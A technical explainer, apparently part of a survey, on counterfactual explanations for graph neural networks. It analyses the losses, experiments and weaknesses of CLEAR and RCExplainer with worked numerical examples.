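CLEAR-VAE's decoder generates the whole graph from 32 numbers and a label, without receiving the original graph. Any edge it fails to reproduce counts as an edit, even if the label did not depend on that edge. CF-GNNExplainer instead starts from an exact copy of the graph and deletes a few edges.

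The numbering of the nodes is also lost, because averaging the node embeddings gives the same vector for any node order. A perfect copy with its nodes reordered would therefore look like a heavily edited graph. To avoid this, Ma and colleagues match the nodes of G′ to those of G before comparing the two, a step they took from GraphVAE, an earlier generator of small graphs.

### The bound and the loss

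Training a VAE normally means maximising a lower bound on the log-probability of the data. For CLEAR-VAE, the bound is

ln P(G′ | Y*, G) ≥ E[ln P(G′ | Z, Y*, G)] − KL(Q(Z | G, Y*) ‖ P(Z | G, Y*))

The left side is the log-probability of the counterfactual, given the original graph and the desired label. Calculating it directly would require summing over every possible Z. On the right, Q is the encoder's distribution over Z, and E is the average over draws from Q. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms.

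The KL divergence in the last term measures how far Q is from the prior P(Z | G, Y*). If both have a variance of 1 in every direction, the divergence equals half the squared distance between their means. CLEAR-VAE also learns the prior, using two small networks that output a mean and a variance for each desired label.

The first term on the right needs a known counterfactual to score. An ordinary VAE has no such difficulty, since the correct output is the input. But no dataset lists the correct counterfactual for each graph, so Ma and colleagues replace this term with a penalty for being far from G and a penalty for having the wrong label. The result is the loss that CLEAR-VAE minimises:

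loss = E[d(G, G′) + α × l(f(G′), Y*)] + KL(Q(Z | G, Y*) ‖ P(Z | G, Y*))

d(G, G′) = d_A(A, Â) + β × d_X(X, X′)

The label loss l is −ln p(Y* | G′), so it is large when the target model f gives the desired label a low probability. The structural distance d_A is the cross-entropy between the original edges and the edge probabilities, and d_X is the Euclidean distance between feature vectors. The main experiments used α = 5 and β = 10.

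After this replacement, the loss is no longer a bound on the log-probability of the counterfactual. The proof in the paper's appendix covers only the original inequality, and the negative penalty is not guaranteed to lie below the term it replaces. A lower loss therefore means a closer graph, a more confident label or a latent distribution nearer the prior, but not necessarily a more probable counterfactual.

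CLEAR-VAE's loss favors copying the input graph, with the label loss as an added penalty. The cross-entropy term is the negative log-probability that sampling each edge independently reproduces the original edges exactly. Without the label loss, the model would therefore be close to an ordinary VAE.

Suppose the input is a five-node cycle and the desired label is "house". Five of the ten pairs of nodes have edges. One possible decoder copies the cycle, giving each pair a 95% chance of staying as it is in the input. Another does the same for nine pairs but gives the tenth, which has no edge in the cycle, a 95% chance of gaining one, which would make a house. The example uses invented probabilities of "house", 0.1 for the first decoder and 0.9 for the second, and leaves out the features and the KL term.

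| | Copy of the cycle | House |
|---|---|---|
| Structural distance | 0.51 | 3.46 |
| Label loss | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| Total with α = 1 | 2.82 | 3.56 |
| Total with α = 5 | 12.03 | 3.98 |

With α = 1, the copy has the lower loss, so training would favour a graph with the wrong label. With α = 5, the house has the lower loss. Even then, all ten random draws come out as intended in only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of samples, and the rest contain at least one unintended difference.

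### What training once buys

Ma and colleagues trained CLEAR for 1,000 passes through the training graphs. For the largest training set they generated themselves, which had 6,000 graphs split into batches of 500, this comes to 12,000 updates. Once trained, CLEAR generated a counterfactual in about 0.01 seconds per graph, compared with 22 to 28 seconds for CF-GNNExplainer and MEG.

The 0.01 seconds is the average time to generate a counterfactual for one graph and does not include training, whose 12,000 updates could not fit into the fraction of a second that the whole test took. Ma and colleagues do not report how long training lasted. If a separate search takes 25 seconds per graph, CLEAR makes up for each hour of training after 144 graphs. It therefore suits someone who needs to explain thousands of predictions from one model, while a chemist with a single molecule would probably do better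 with a search.

The savings also depend on the target model f staying the same, because f appears in CLEAR's loss and a new version requires retraining. CLEAR also needs a collection of graphs to train on, which Prado-Romero and colleagues regard as a drawback when the data are private.

Unlike CF-GNNExplainer, CLEAR generates a counterfactual in a single pass without querying the target model, so the user has to test the result on that model and sample another if it fails.

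### Results on three datasets

The experiments used one fully synthetic dataset and two with real graphs, but the labels were simulated in all three. In Community, each graph has two groups of ten nodes, and the label depends on the number of edges in the first group. In IMDB-M, the nodes are actors, and an edge joins two actors who worked on the same film. The label depends on how densely the actors are connected.

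Ogbg-molhiv contains real molecules, but Ma and colleagues replaced their real label with an artificial one. They gave each atom a random number between 0 and 1 and made the label depend on the average of these numbers. The bonds do not affect the label.

(The published formula for this label cannot be quite right. It draws the label at random with a probability that rarely leaves the range from 0.47 to 0.53, so no classifier could do much better than guessing. The target model was 90% accurate, which suggests that the labels really came from a simple cutoff.)

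The comparison covered 20 test graphs from each dataset because some of the other explainers were slow. CLEAR generated three counterfactuals per graph, and the results are averages over ten runs. Proximity is the share of adjacency matrix entries that stay the same.

| Explainer | Validity: Community | Ogbg-molhiv | IMDB-M | Proximity: Community | Ogbg-molhiv | IMDB-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
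| CLEAR | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| MEG | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Random deletion | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.75 |

CLEAR leads CF-GNNExplainer by four points on Community and one point on IMDB-M. With 20 test graphs, each graph accounts for five points. The standard deviations across runs were between one and four points, so these results do not establish that CLEAR changes the label more reliably.

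The gap on Ogbg-molhiv is large because the label depends on a node feature, and CLEAR can change node features, while the versions of the other explainers in this experiment could change only the structure. The result shows that editing features helps when the label depends on them, but it provides no evidence about chemistry.

The other explainers also ran under unfavourable conditions. CF-GNNExplainer had 150 iterations per graph, although Lucic and colleagues had settled on 500. MEG ran without its chemical rules so that it could handle other kinds of graph. CF-GNNExplainer's proximity of 0.72 on Community corresponds to about 53 changed pairs of nodes, although the average graph has only 45 edges to delete. In the original experiments it typically deleted about two edges. The adapted version either deleted nearly every edge or worked differently from the original, so it is a weak baseline.

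CLEAR's own edits were large. A Community graph has 190 pairs of nodes, so a proximity of 0.77 means that about 44 pairs changed. Deleting every edge in an average graph would score nearly the same, 0.76. If the target model follows the intended rule, the nearest counterfactual should need only about 12 edits on average, because the first group has between 0 and 45 edges and the cutoff is near the middle of that range.

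Plots in the paper show that CLEAR-VAE's counterfactuals bring the number of edges in the first group just past the cutoff, from above or below. Most of the 44 edits must therefore move edges around without helping to change the label, as one would expect from a decoder that rebuilds the graph from a short vector. A longer vector might not solve the problem, since sizes from 8 to 64 gave similar results on Ogbg-molhiv.

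CLEAR's proximity for node features was 0.91, 0.92 and 0.99, and the paper's table has "N/A" for every other explainer. But an explainer that leaves the features unchanged would score exactly 1. The measure is also lenient because it uses cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors, so doubling all of a node's features would not lower the score.

### Removing one part at a time

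Ma and colleagues also removed parts of CLEAR and tested each reduced version on the full test sets. Removing the label loss sharply reduced validity. Removing the penalty on structural distance, on feature distance, or on both produced counterfactuals that were further from the originals. Removing the auxiliary variable, which leaves CLEAR-VAE, mainly lowered a separate score for causal consistency.

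Ma and colleagues then varied α from 0.01 to 10 and β from 0.01 to 100 on Ogbg-molhiv. The settings shifted the balance between changing the label and staying close to the original graph, but they describe CLEAR as not very sensitive to these parameters overall.

### Whether the target model is a black box

According to Ma and colleagues, CLEAR needs only the target model's predictions, so the model can be "a black box with unknown structure". Prado-Romero and colleagues likewise list CLEAR among the methods that need no access to the model's internals. The loss suggests otherwise. To train the decoder's weights θ by gradient descent, the program has to calculate how the label loss responds to them:

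∂l/∂θ = ∂l/∂f × ∂f/∂G′ × ∂G′/∂θ

The middle factor is the gradient of the target model's output with respect to its input graph, which a service that returns only predictions does not supply. The gradient could be estimated from predictions alone, for example by trying many slightly different graphs, but the paper describes no such method. It calls CLEAR "differentiable" and trains it with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent. The target model was a three-layer GCN, whose gradients the software can calculate automatically.

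Validity fell sharply in the experiment without the label loss, which is further evidence. If no gradient passed through f, the label loss could not influence the decoder's weights, and removing it would make no difference. Gradients therefore almost certainly pass through f during training.

Kakkad and colleagues classify explainers that need a model's parameters or gradients as white-box. By that standard, CLEAR is white-box during training but needs nothing from the target model afterwards. It can still be called model-agnostic in a narrower sense, because it should work with any GNN that has usable gradients.

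A later test by Prado-Romero and colleagues, who ran CLEAR on three other datasets, is consistent with this. In two of them, the target model was a fixed rule with no gradients. One rule checked whether a graph contained a cycle, and the other looked at which regions of a brain network were active together. CLEAR's validity was 0.53 and 0.47 on these two datasets, compared with 0.87 on the molecules of BBBP, where the target model was a GCN.

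That comparison is only suggestive. Randomly switching 5% of the node pairs in BBBP gave a validity of 0.85, so the GCN's label was easy to change. The brain dataset had only 101 graphs, which is very few for training a generator.

Without access to the target model's gradients, an explainer can train a second network to imitate the model and use that network's gradients instead. GREASE, an explainer for recommender systems that Prado-Romero and colleagues describe, uses such a substitute. A counterfactual found this way might change the substitute's label without changing the target model's.

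The coin tosses in step 4 have no useful gradient either, and Ma and colleagues do not explain how training handles this. The simplest solution would be to give f the probabilities in Â directly, though the label may then change once each edge is set to 0 or 1.

### Molecules and larger graphs

The decoder gives each pair of atoms one probability, which can represent whether a bond exists but not its type. Benzene and cyclohexane, for example, are both rings of six carbon atoms, but they differ in their bond types and number of hydrogen atoms. If a dataset omits the hydrogens, as many do, the two molecules have the same adjacency matrix.

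The new node features are also unrestricted numbers, so an atom's atomic number could come out as 6.4, between carbon and nitrogen. Nothing in the loss enforces valence. Later generators address some of these problems by building in more knowledge of realistic graphs.

Large graphs are another obstacle for CLEAR, as they are for XPlore, because CLEAR's decoder must produce an output for every pair of nodes. The largest graphs in the experiments had 20 nodes in Community, 30 in Ogbg-molhiv and 15 in IMDB-M. A graph with 400 nodes has 79,800 pairs. If the decoder got 1% of them wrong, it would make about 800 unnecessary edits, more than the number of edges in an average REDDIT-BINARY graph.

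The brain networks that Prado-Romero and colleagues used have 116 nodes and about 656 edges each. CLEAR's counterfactuals for these networks differed from the originals by an average of 1,740 edits.

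## Causal consistency in CLEAR

CLEAR-VAE's loss rewards counterfactuals that are close to the original graph and have the desired label, but it ignores how a change to one part of a graph affects the rest. Ma and colleagues give the example of a research team that wants to win a grant. If more collaboration also improves the team's culture, for instance by making members more engaged, then a counterfactual that adds collaborations but leaves the culture unchanged describes a team that is unlikely to exist. CLEAR's auxiliary variable is meant to make its counterfactuals more consistent with such causal relations.

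### Structural causal models

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations that describe how each variable gets its value. Exogenous variables U come from outside the model, and endogenous variables V are the ones the model explains. Each endogenous variable has its own equation:

Vᵢ = Fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

PAᵢ stands for the "parents" of Vᵢ, the other variables that directly cause it. In the equation, changing a parent changes Vᵢ, but setting Vᵢ by hand does not change its parents.

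For example, suppose culture = 0.5 × collaborations + U. A team has 6 collaborations and a culture score of 5, so its U is 2. To find what its culture score would have been with 10 collaborations, we keep U at 2 and recalculate, which gives 7.

Ma and colleagues say that a counterfactual satisfies causality if the change from the original graph G to the counterfactual G′ is consistent with the underlying structural causal model (SCM). In the grant example, adding four collaborations and raising the culture score to 7 satisfies this definition, but adding them and leaving the score at 5 does not. Ma and colleagues assume that culture usually has no effect on whether the team wins the grant, so the target model may give both counterfactuals the same label.

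### Why observations do not identify the causes

Most earlier methods that account for causality require prior knowledge from the user, such as a diagram of which variables affect which. This knowledge is often unavailable, especially for graphs, so CLEAR is designed to use observational data alone. This is difficult because different SCMs can produce the same data.

Let c be collaboration and t be culture, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. U₁ and U₂ are independent and normally distributed, with the same mean and variance. Compare two models:

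Model A: c = U₁ and t = 0.8c + 0.6U₂

Model B: t = U₁ and c = 0.8t + 0.6U₂

In both models, c and t are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, so we can't distinguish the models by observing teams, no matter how many we observe. But their counterfactuals differ. If a team raises c by 1, its culture rises by 0.8 in model A and stays the same in model B.

### The auxiliary variable

CLEAR borrows its approach from independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them, such as individual voices from recordings of several people talking at once. In nonlinear ICA, the mixing can be any smooth, invertible function. A VAE similarly treats the data as generated from hidden variables Z. In both cases, different versions of the hidden variables can produce the same distribution of data.

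According to Ma and colleagues, earlier research showed that an additional observed variable S, such as a time index or a class label, makes it easier to identify the sources. They connect this to causality by treating the exogenous variables of an SCM as the sources and its equations as the mixing function. CLEAR therefore receives a value of S for every graph, and assumes that the prior on Z factorises once S is known:

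P(Z | S) = P(Z₁ | S) × P(Z₂ | S) × … × P(Z₃₂ | S)

The 32 entries of Z are independent of each other among graphs with the same S. The exogenous variables also vary less within each of these groups, so fewer SCMs can account for the data.

The Community dataset shows how this can help. The two groups of nodes in each graph have edge rates p₁ and p₂, which obey

p₂ = U₂ − 0.15p₁

U₂ lies between 0.15 and 1, and S is a whole number from 0 to 9 that records which tenth of this range it falls in. Over the whole dataset, p₁ accounts for only 3% of the variance in p₂, because U₂ varies so much. Among graphs with the same S, it accounts for 76%. (The observed edges show the relation less clearly, because they are random draws at these rates.)

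The encoder and the networks that learn the prior both receive S. The loss is the same as for CLEAR-VAE except for the KL term, which becomes

KL(Q(Z | G, S, Y*) ‖ P(Z | G, S, Y*))

No term in CLEAR's objective penalises a counterfactual for breaking a causal relation. The distance term works against consistency because it penalises a change in culture that the new label does not require. Any causal consistency has to come from what Z represents.

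### What the proof covers

Ma and colleagues prove that the lower bound from the previous section still holds when every probability in it is also conditioned on S. The proof never uses the assumption that the prior factorises. The proof holds for any S, including a column of random numbers, so it cannot show that CLEAR recovers the true causal model.

That part is a hope, and the paper describes it as "an initial exploration". Results from nonlinear ICA do not automatically carry over, because they assume smooth and invertible mixing, but an edge is either present or absent, and many values of Z lead to the same edges. They also concern models that reproduce the observed data, while CLEAR's loss favors graphs whose label differs from the input's.

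In a later comparison, Villia and colleagues make a different criticism, that CLEAR requires an underlying causal model of the data, which is often unavailable. This is misleading, because the user does not have to supply any equations or causal diagram. The review *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025) describes CLEAR correctly on this point. The user does need a suitable S, which may be just as hard to find, because S has to carry information about the exogenous variables.

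### The causality scores

Scoring causal consistency requires a known causal relation, so Ma and colleagues simulated one in each dataset, along with the labels. In Community, p₂ falls as p₁ rises, so the second group's average degree (edges per node) should move in the opposite direction to the first group's. In Ogbg-molhiv, they added a second artificial atom feature that rises with the feature used to generate the label. In IMDB-M, they gave the actors an artificial feature that rises with the network's average degree. For each dataset, they constructed S to narrow down the relevant exogenous variable.

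The causality score is the share of counterfactuals in which the second variable moves in the right direction. It does not measure whether the change is the right size.

| Explainer | What it edits | Community | Ogbg-molhiv | IMDB-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | Edges and features | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Random editing | Adds and deletes edges | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Random insertion | Adds edges | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
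| Random deletion | Deletes edges | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | Deletes edges | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| MEG | Adds and deletes nodes and edges | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

CLEAR scores highest on all three datasets, but the comparison used only 20 test graphs from each. On Community, it leads random editing by 13 points, and the choice of graphs alone gives its score a standard error of up to 11 points if the ten runs shared the same 20 graphs.

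Part of the gap on Community arises because the explainers can make different kinds of edits. One group's average degree has to rise while the other's falls, and an explainer that only deletes edges cannot raise either average. Random editing can raise one and lower the other, so its 0.52 is a fairer comparison than the 0.03 for random deletion.

There is also a problem with the rule itself. The paper prints it for Community as

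(first degree rises ⇒ second falls) OR (first degree falls ⇒ second rises)

In logic, an implication is true whenever its condition is false. The first degree cannot both rise and fall, so at least one of the two implications is always true, and every counterfactual would score 1. The appendix repeats the same formula, so it does not clarify what the experiment counted.

One possible correction is to replace OR with AND, and another is to count only cases in which both variables move in the right directions. Either would explain why random deletion scores close to zero on Community, but not the scores on the other two datasets. In Ogbg-molhiv, the rule concerns only node features, which random editing doesn't change. Random editing should therefore score 1 under the first correction and 0 under the second, but it scored 0.46. In IMDB-M, random deletion lowers the average degree without changing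 the feature, which breaks the rule under both corrections, yet it scored 0.53. This makes CLEAR's lead on these two datasets hard to interpret.

Even on Community, a score of 0.65 is weak evidence that CLEAR has learned the causal relation. S alone accounts for 96% of the variance in p₂. A rough calculation from the published equations suggests that a generator would score about 0.6 if it ignored the first group and gave the second group a typical density for its S. When the first group is sparse, the second tends to be slightly denser than is typical for its S, so giving it a typical density usually changes it in the right direction.

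If everything else about the graph stays fixed, perfect counterfactuals would score only about 0.7 under the strict rule. Crossing the cutoff for the label changes p₁ by about 0.25 on average, which changes p₂ by less than 0.04, or fewer than two edges. So in about 28% of cases no edge in the second group changes, and the rule would count these as failures. A score of 0.65 therefore doesn't show whether a generator has learned the relation or only uses S.

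The lower causality score of CLEAR-VAE, which lacks S, is better evidence, because both versions can make the same edits and the experiment used the full test sets. In plots of the Community counterfactuals, CLEAR also keeps graphs with similar values of S together, much as in the original data, while CLEAR-VAE does so less well. Both results support the claim that S helps CLEAR preserve information about U₂. They do not show that an S found in real data would work as well as one constructed for the experiment.

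Mohammadi, Müller and colleagues partly reproduced CLEAR's results in *Quantitative Assessment of GNN Counterfactual Explanation Robustness and Reproducibility under Adversarial Influence*, published in December 2025. They report a validity of 0.91 on IMDB-M, compared with the original 0.96. They could not test Community because its data were unavailable, and they did not measure causal consistency.

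### Explaining the model or advising a person

Whether a counterfactual should respect causal relations depends on its purpose. Someone who wants a different decision has to act in the world, where one change leads to others. Krauss (2025) argues in *Causal CSSE* that accounting for causal relations between attributes makes counterfactuals more realistic and applicable.

Suppose a model approves a team if its number of collaborations minus its weekly hours of administration is at least 5. A team with 6 collaborations and 3 hours of administration scores 3. The nearest counterfactual that changes only collaborations has 8 of them. But if each new collaboration adds half an hour of administration, the team would then score only 4, and it would need 10 collaborations to be approved.

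Causally consistent counterfactuals can mislead someone who wants to know which inputs the model uses. The target model is a fixed function of its inputs and will classify any combination of them, including combinations that could not occur in the world. In the grant example, a causally consistent counterfactual changes the team's culture even though culture has no effect on the decision, so a reader could easily conclude that the model takes culture into account. An audit for racial bias would have the same problem if a counterfactual changed an applicant's race and income together, because the counterfactual would not show which of them changed the decision.

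One argument for causal consistency is that changing inputs independently may produce graphs unlike any in the training data. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* warns that a model's predictions become unreliable on such graphs. But this warning applies to simulated interventions in general, so a large enough change can cause the same problem even if it is causally consistent.

One objection is that causal consistency is only as good as the causal model behind it. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) reports a test on face photographs in which using the wrong causal graph produced a very different counterfactual. CLEAR is harder to check because any causal relations it has learned are hidden in its weights.

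Advice also depends on whether the target model makes the decision or only predicts it. In the loan example, software makes the decision, so changing its output changes the outcome. But if a model only predicts what a grant committee will decide, a change that raises the predicted chance of success may have no effect on the committee, even if the counterfactual respects every causal relation among the inputs.

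A causal model of the inputs can still help to explain the target model, as long as it is clear which question is being asked. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) varies one input and uses a causal model to determine how the others respond. It distinguishes causal relations in the data from the target model's formal dependence on its inputs. For example, suppose a model's score is collaborations plus culture, and each collaboration raises culture by 0.5. Adding one collaboration raises the score by 1 if culture stays fixed, which is the model's direct use of collaborations. If culture responds, the score rises by 1.5, which is what would happen to a team that added a collaboration.

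A user can find out which changes in a counterfactual were needed to flip the decision by undoing some of the edits and running the target model again. If the counterfactual keeps its new label when the culture score returns to its original value, the change in culture was not needed, and the explanation can present it as a consequence of the other edits. This is easy with two variables, but CLEAR's counterfactuals for Community change about 44 pairs of nodes, so the user would have to test the edits in groups.

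## RCExplainer: explanations from shared decision boundaries

An explainer that runs a new search for every graph may give very different answers for two nearly identical graphs. Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks*, designed RCExplainer to avoid this. Like CLEAR, RCExplainer trains a neural network once and then applies it to new graphs. But this network only chooses edges to delete, and it learns which ones to delete by using the target model's decision boundaries, which are shared by many graphs.

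Bajaj and colleagues define a robust counterfactual explanation of a graph G as a small set S of its edges with two properties:

1. Deleting S causes the largest drop in the target model's confidence in its original label.
2. S does not change when random noise alters the edges of G and the features of its nodes.

The first property requires high fidelity but not a new label. The second property, as written, does not allow S to change at all, but the experiments measure how much it changes.

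### How a network divides its embedding space

RCExplainer treats the target model as two parts. The graph-convolution layers turn a graph into an embedding x, a point in d-dimensional space. The fully connected layers then turn x into a score for each class. RCExplainer looks for decision boundaries in the embedding space because Bajaj and colleagues consider embeddings more meaningful and less sensitive to noise than the raw edges and features.

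The method assumes that the target model uses piecewise linear activation functions. The most common is ReLU, which outputs max(0, z) for an input z. A ReLU neuron is "on" if z is positive and "off" otherwise.

If we fix which neurons are on, each layer is a linear function of the one before, so the class scores are a linear function of x. The points that produce this on-off pattern are those that satisfy one linear inequality per neuron, and they form a convex region with flat sides, called a polytope. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, proved that every on-off pattern corresponds to one such region, where the network acts as a single linear classifier.

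A network with 22 hidden neurons has about 4.2 million possible patterns. When Chu and colleagues trained one on 20,000 points in a plane, only 266 patterns occurred.

Each linear classifier has a flat surface on which its top two classes tie. If this surface crosses the classifier's region, the region contains points with different labels; otherwise, every point in the region has the same label. The target model's real decision boundary is made of pieces of these surfaces joined together. Bajaj and colleagues call the surfaces linear decision boundaries and extend each one across the whole space. If we had all of them, they would cut the space into cells that each contain only one label.

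### Sampling a boundary from a graph

In the worst case, the number of boundaries grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so RCExplainer works with a sample. It takes a training graph with embedding α and calculates g(α), the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores. The boundary is then w·x + b = 0, where

w = gradient of g at α

b = g(α) − w·α

This extends the gap in a straight line from α to where it would reach zero. For example, suppose a graph is at x₁ = 2 and the gap near it is x₁ − 1. The gap at the graph is 1 and its slope is 1, so b = 1 − 2 = −1, and the boundary is x₁ − 1 = 0.

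The formula must use the class scores before the softmax function converts them into probabilities, as in the work of Chu and colleagues. Bajaj and colleagues describe the output of the fully connected layers as a probability distribution, but probabilities are not a linear function of x. In this two-class example, using probabilities would put the boundary at 0.82 instead of 1.

Even with the right scores, the label does not always change at a sampled boundary. Suppose the gap is 1 + 2 × max(0, x₁ − 2). For a graph at x₁ = 3, the gap is 3 and the slope is 2, so the formula gives the boundary 2x₁ − 3 = 0, or x₁ = 1.5. But the neuron switches off below x₁ = 2 and the gap stays at 1, so the model gives the same label on both sides of x₁ = 1.5.

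### Choosing boundaries that many graphs share

RCExplainer next combines sampled boundaries into decision regions. A good decision region for class c contains many training graphs that the target model labels c, and few or none that it labels differently. Finding the best combination is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, so RCExplainer builds each region greedily:

1. Start with no boundaries, so that the region is the whole space.
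2. For each unused boundary, count how many graphs of class c it would exclude from the region, and how many other graphs.
3. Add the boundary with the lowest ratio (class-c graphs excluded + ε) / (other graphs excluded).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the number of other graphs in the region is no higher than a tolerance δ.

For example, suppose the target model labels 100 molecules mutagenic and 80 non-mutagenic, and RCExplainer is building a region for the mutagenic class. Boundary A would exclude no mutagenic molecules and 10 non-mutagenic ones, boundary B would exclude 2 and 50, and boundary C would exclude 30 and 75. With ε = 0.01, the ratios are 0.001, 0.04 and 0.40, so RCExplainer adds A first and then recalculates the ratios for B and C. If several boundaries exclude no mutagenic molecules, the small constant ε breaks the tie in favour of the one that excludes the most non-mutagenic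 molecules.

The tolerance δ is the number of graphs from other classes that would remain in the region if it used every sampled boundary. It can be above zero because the sample may miss a boundary that separates the classes, so a decision region can contain a few graphs from other classes.

One region may not cover the whole class, so RCExplainer sets aside the graphs that the first region covers, builds another region from the rest, and repeats this until it has covered every graph in the class. It then does the same for the next class.

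Bajaj and colleagues sampled 50 boundaries per class, which was enough to cover every graph. On BA-Community, a synthetic node-classification dataset, fidelity improved as the sample grew from 10 to 50 boundaries and then levelled off.

The RCExplainer paper does not report how many regions the greedy procedure produced or how many graphs each one covered, although the case for shared boundaries depends on these numbers. Later regions are built from graphs that earlier regions did not cover, and some may cover only one graph, in which case no other graph shares their boundaries. At the other extreme, if the target model has two classes and only one linear layer after the embedding, every graph gives the same boundary. Each class then has exactly one region, and the greedy procedure has only one boundary to choose from.

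### Scoring each edge

The explanation itself comes from a small neural network f, with two fully connected layers and a hidden layer of 64 neurons. For an edge between nodes i and j, it receives the embeddings zᵢ and zⱼ from the target model's last convolution layer and outputs a probability:

Mᵢⱼ = f(zᵢ, zⱼ)

The explanation S consists of all edges with a probability above 0.5. Pairs of nodes without an edge always get a probability of 0, so RCExplainer can delete edges but not add them. *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (2023) points out that it does not change node features either.

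The same network scores every edge in every graph, so computation grows with the number of edges, whereas in CLEAR it grows with the number of node pairs.

One drawback of RCExplainer is that it must give two edges the same score if the nodes at their ends have the same embeddings. In BA-2Motifs, all nodes have the same features, and a single edge joins the five-node cycle to the rest of the graph. The cycle is symmetric around the node where that edge attaches, so the two cycle edges at that node always get equal scores. RCExplainer has to delete both or neither, although deleting one would break the cycle.

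RCExplainer needs more access to the target model than CLEAR does. Both need gradients during training, but RCExplainer also needs the model's internal node embeddings for every new graph.

### The four terms of the loss

Selecting edges is a yes-or-no choice, so training replaces it with two weighted copies of G. The first copy represents the explanation alone and gives each edge weight Mᵢⱼ. The second represents what remains after deleting the explanation and gives each edge weight 1 − Mᵢⱼ. An edge with a score of 0.9 is therefore almost fully present in the explanation and almost absent from the remainder.

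Training minimises the following loss, added up over all training graphs:

loss = λ × L_same + (1 − λ) × L_opp + β × R_sparse + μ × R_discrete

The first two terms use the boundaries of the decision region that contains G. For boundary i, let Bᵢ(x) = wᵢ·x + bᵢ. The sign of Bᵢ shows which side of the boundary a point is on, and its size is proportional to the distance from the boundary. Writing Bᵢ(G) for the value at the embedding of G,

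L_same = average over i of σ(−Bᵢ(G) × Bᵢ(explanation))

L_opp = minimum over i of σ(Bᵢ(G) × Bᵢ(remainder))

where σ is the sigmoid function. L_same is low when the explanation alone is on the same side of the boundaries as G, and L_opp is low when the remainder is on the other side of at least one.

Take the single boundary x₁ − 1 = 0 from before, and suppose G is at x₁ = 2, the explanation alone is at 1.5 and the remainder is at 0.5. The values of B are 1, 0.5 and −0.5, so

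L_same = σ(−1 × 0.5) = σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.38

L_opp = σ(1 × −0.5) = σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.38

Both terms are below 0.5, their value on the boundary. If deleting the edges had only moved the remainder to 1.5, L_opp would be σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62, and training would raise the scores of edges whose removal moves the remainder toward the boundary.

The difference between the average and the minimum matters when the region has more than one boundary. Suppose it has a second boundary, with B₂ = 1 for G, −1 for the explanation and 2 for the remainder. The explanation is on the wrong side of this boundary, which adds σ(1) ≈ 0.73 to the values being averaged and raises L_same to 0.55. The remainder has not crossed the second boundary, but L_opp stays at 0.38 because crossing one boundary is enough to leave the region.

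Leaving the region does not guarantee a new label. The remainder might land in another region of the same class, or cross part of a sampled boundary where the label does not change. L_opp would be low in either case, so the user has to check the label, as with CLEAR.

Graphs close to a boundary also have little influence on training. If B(G) is 0.01, both products are close to zero and both terms stay near 0.5 whichever edges f selects, unless the other embedding is very far from the boundary. Yet these graphs may need the fewest edits to change label.

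The other two terms control the edge scores. R_sparse is the sum of all entries of M, so it favours explanations with fewer edges. R_discrete is the average entropy of the entries. A score of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.69 and a score of 0.95 has an entropy of 0.20, so this term pushes scores toward 0 or 1. This makes the weighted copies resemble the graphs the user will get.

For graph classification, Bajaj and colleagues set λ to 0.1, which gives L_opp nine times the weight of L_same and produced the best fidelity on BA-2Motifs of the values they tried. They set β to 0.00006 for BA-2Motifs and NCI1, so fully selecting one more edge adds only about 0.0001 to the loss. Such a small penalty does little to steer RCExplainer toward the nearest counterfactual, whereas CF-GNNExplainer penalized each deletion by 0.5.

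A user who wants a particular new label can train f with only the boundary between the original class and the desired one. The appendix to *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* demonstrates this on a synthetic dataset with three classes. Each graph contains two motifs, and each pair of classes shares one motif. For a graph from class 1, RCExplainer selected the motif that class 2 lacks when trained with the class 2 boundary, and the other motif when trained with the class 3 boundary.

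### Fidelity and speed

The main experiments used BA-2Motifs and two datasets of real molecules, Mutagenicity and NCI1. Mutagenicity has 4,337 molecules, which the target model classifies as mutagenic or not. NCI1 has 4,110 compounds labeled for activity against lung cancer. The target models were GCNs with three convolution layers. Their test accuracy was 91% on BA-2Motifs and Mutagenicity and 84% on NCI1.

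Deleting more edges usually lowers the model's confidence further, so Bajaj and colleagues compared explainers at equal sparsity. They defined sparsity as the share of edges that remain and tested values from 75% to 95%. An average Mutagenicity molecule has about 31 edges, so an explainer would delete about eight at 75% sparsity and one or two at 95%.

Averaged over ten runs, RCExplainer had the highest fidelity at every level on all three datasets. Among the earlier methods, CF-GNNExplainer had the highest. The results appear only in plots, whose scales reach 0.7 for Mutagenicity and 0.5 for the other two datasets.

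These results do not show how often RCExplainer changes the label, because Bajaj and colleagues do not report validity.

The fidelity scores also cover only graphs with a positive label, such as mutagenic molecules. This suits an explainer that deletes edges, because turning a non-mutagenic molecule into a mutagenic one may require new atoms.

The comparison with CF-GNNExplainer is also weak because, according to the paper's appendix, its code was unavailable, while the other explainers had public code. The fidelity and running time reported for CF-GNNExplainer therefore probably come from a version that Bajaj and colleagues wrote themselves. SubgraphX did much worse than in its original evaluation because they deleted the edges in its explanations, whereas its designers had set the features of the selected nodes to zero.

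In one of the appendix's examples, a mutagenic molecule has two NO₂ groups. RCExplainer selected both and gave the highest scores to the bonds that attach them to the carbon rings. This explanation is sensible, since deleting only one group might not have changed the prediction, but it covers only one molecule.

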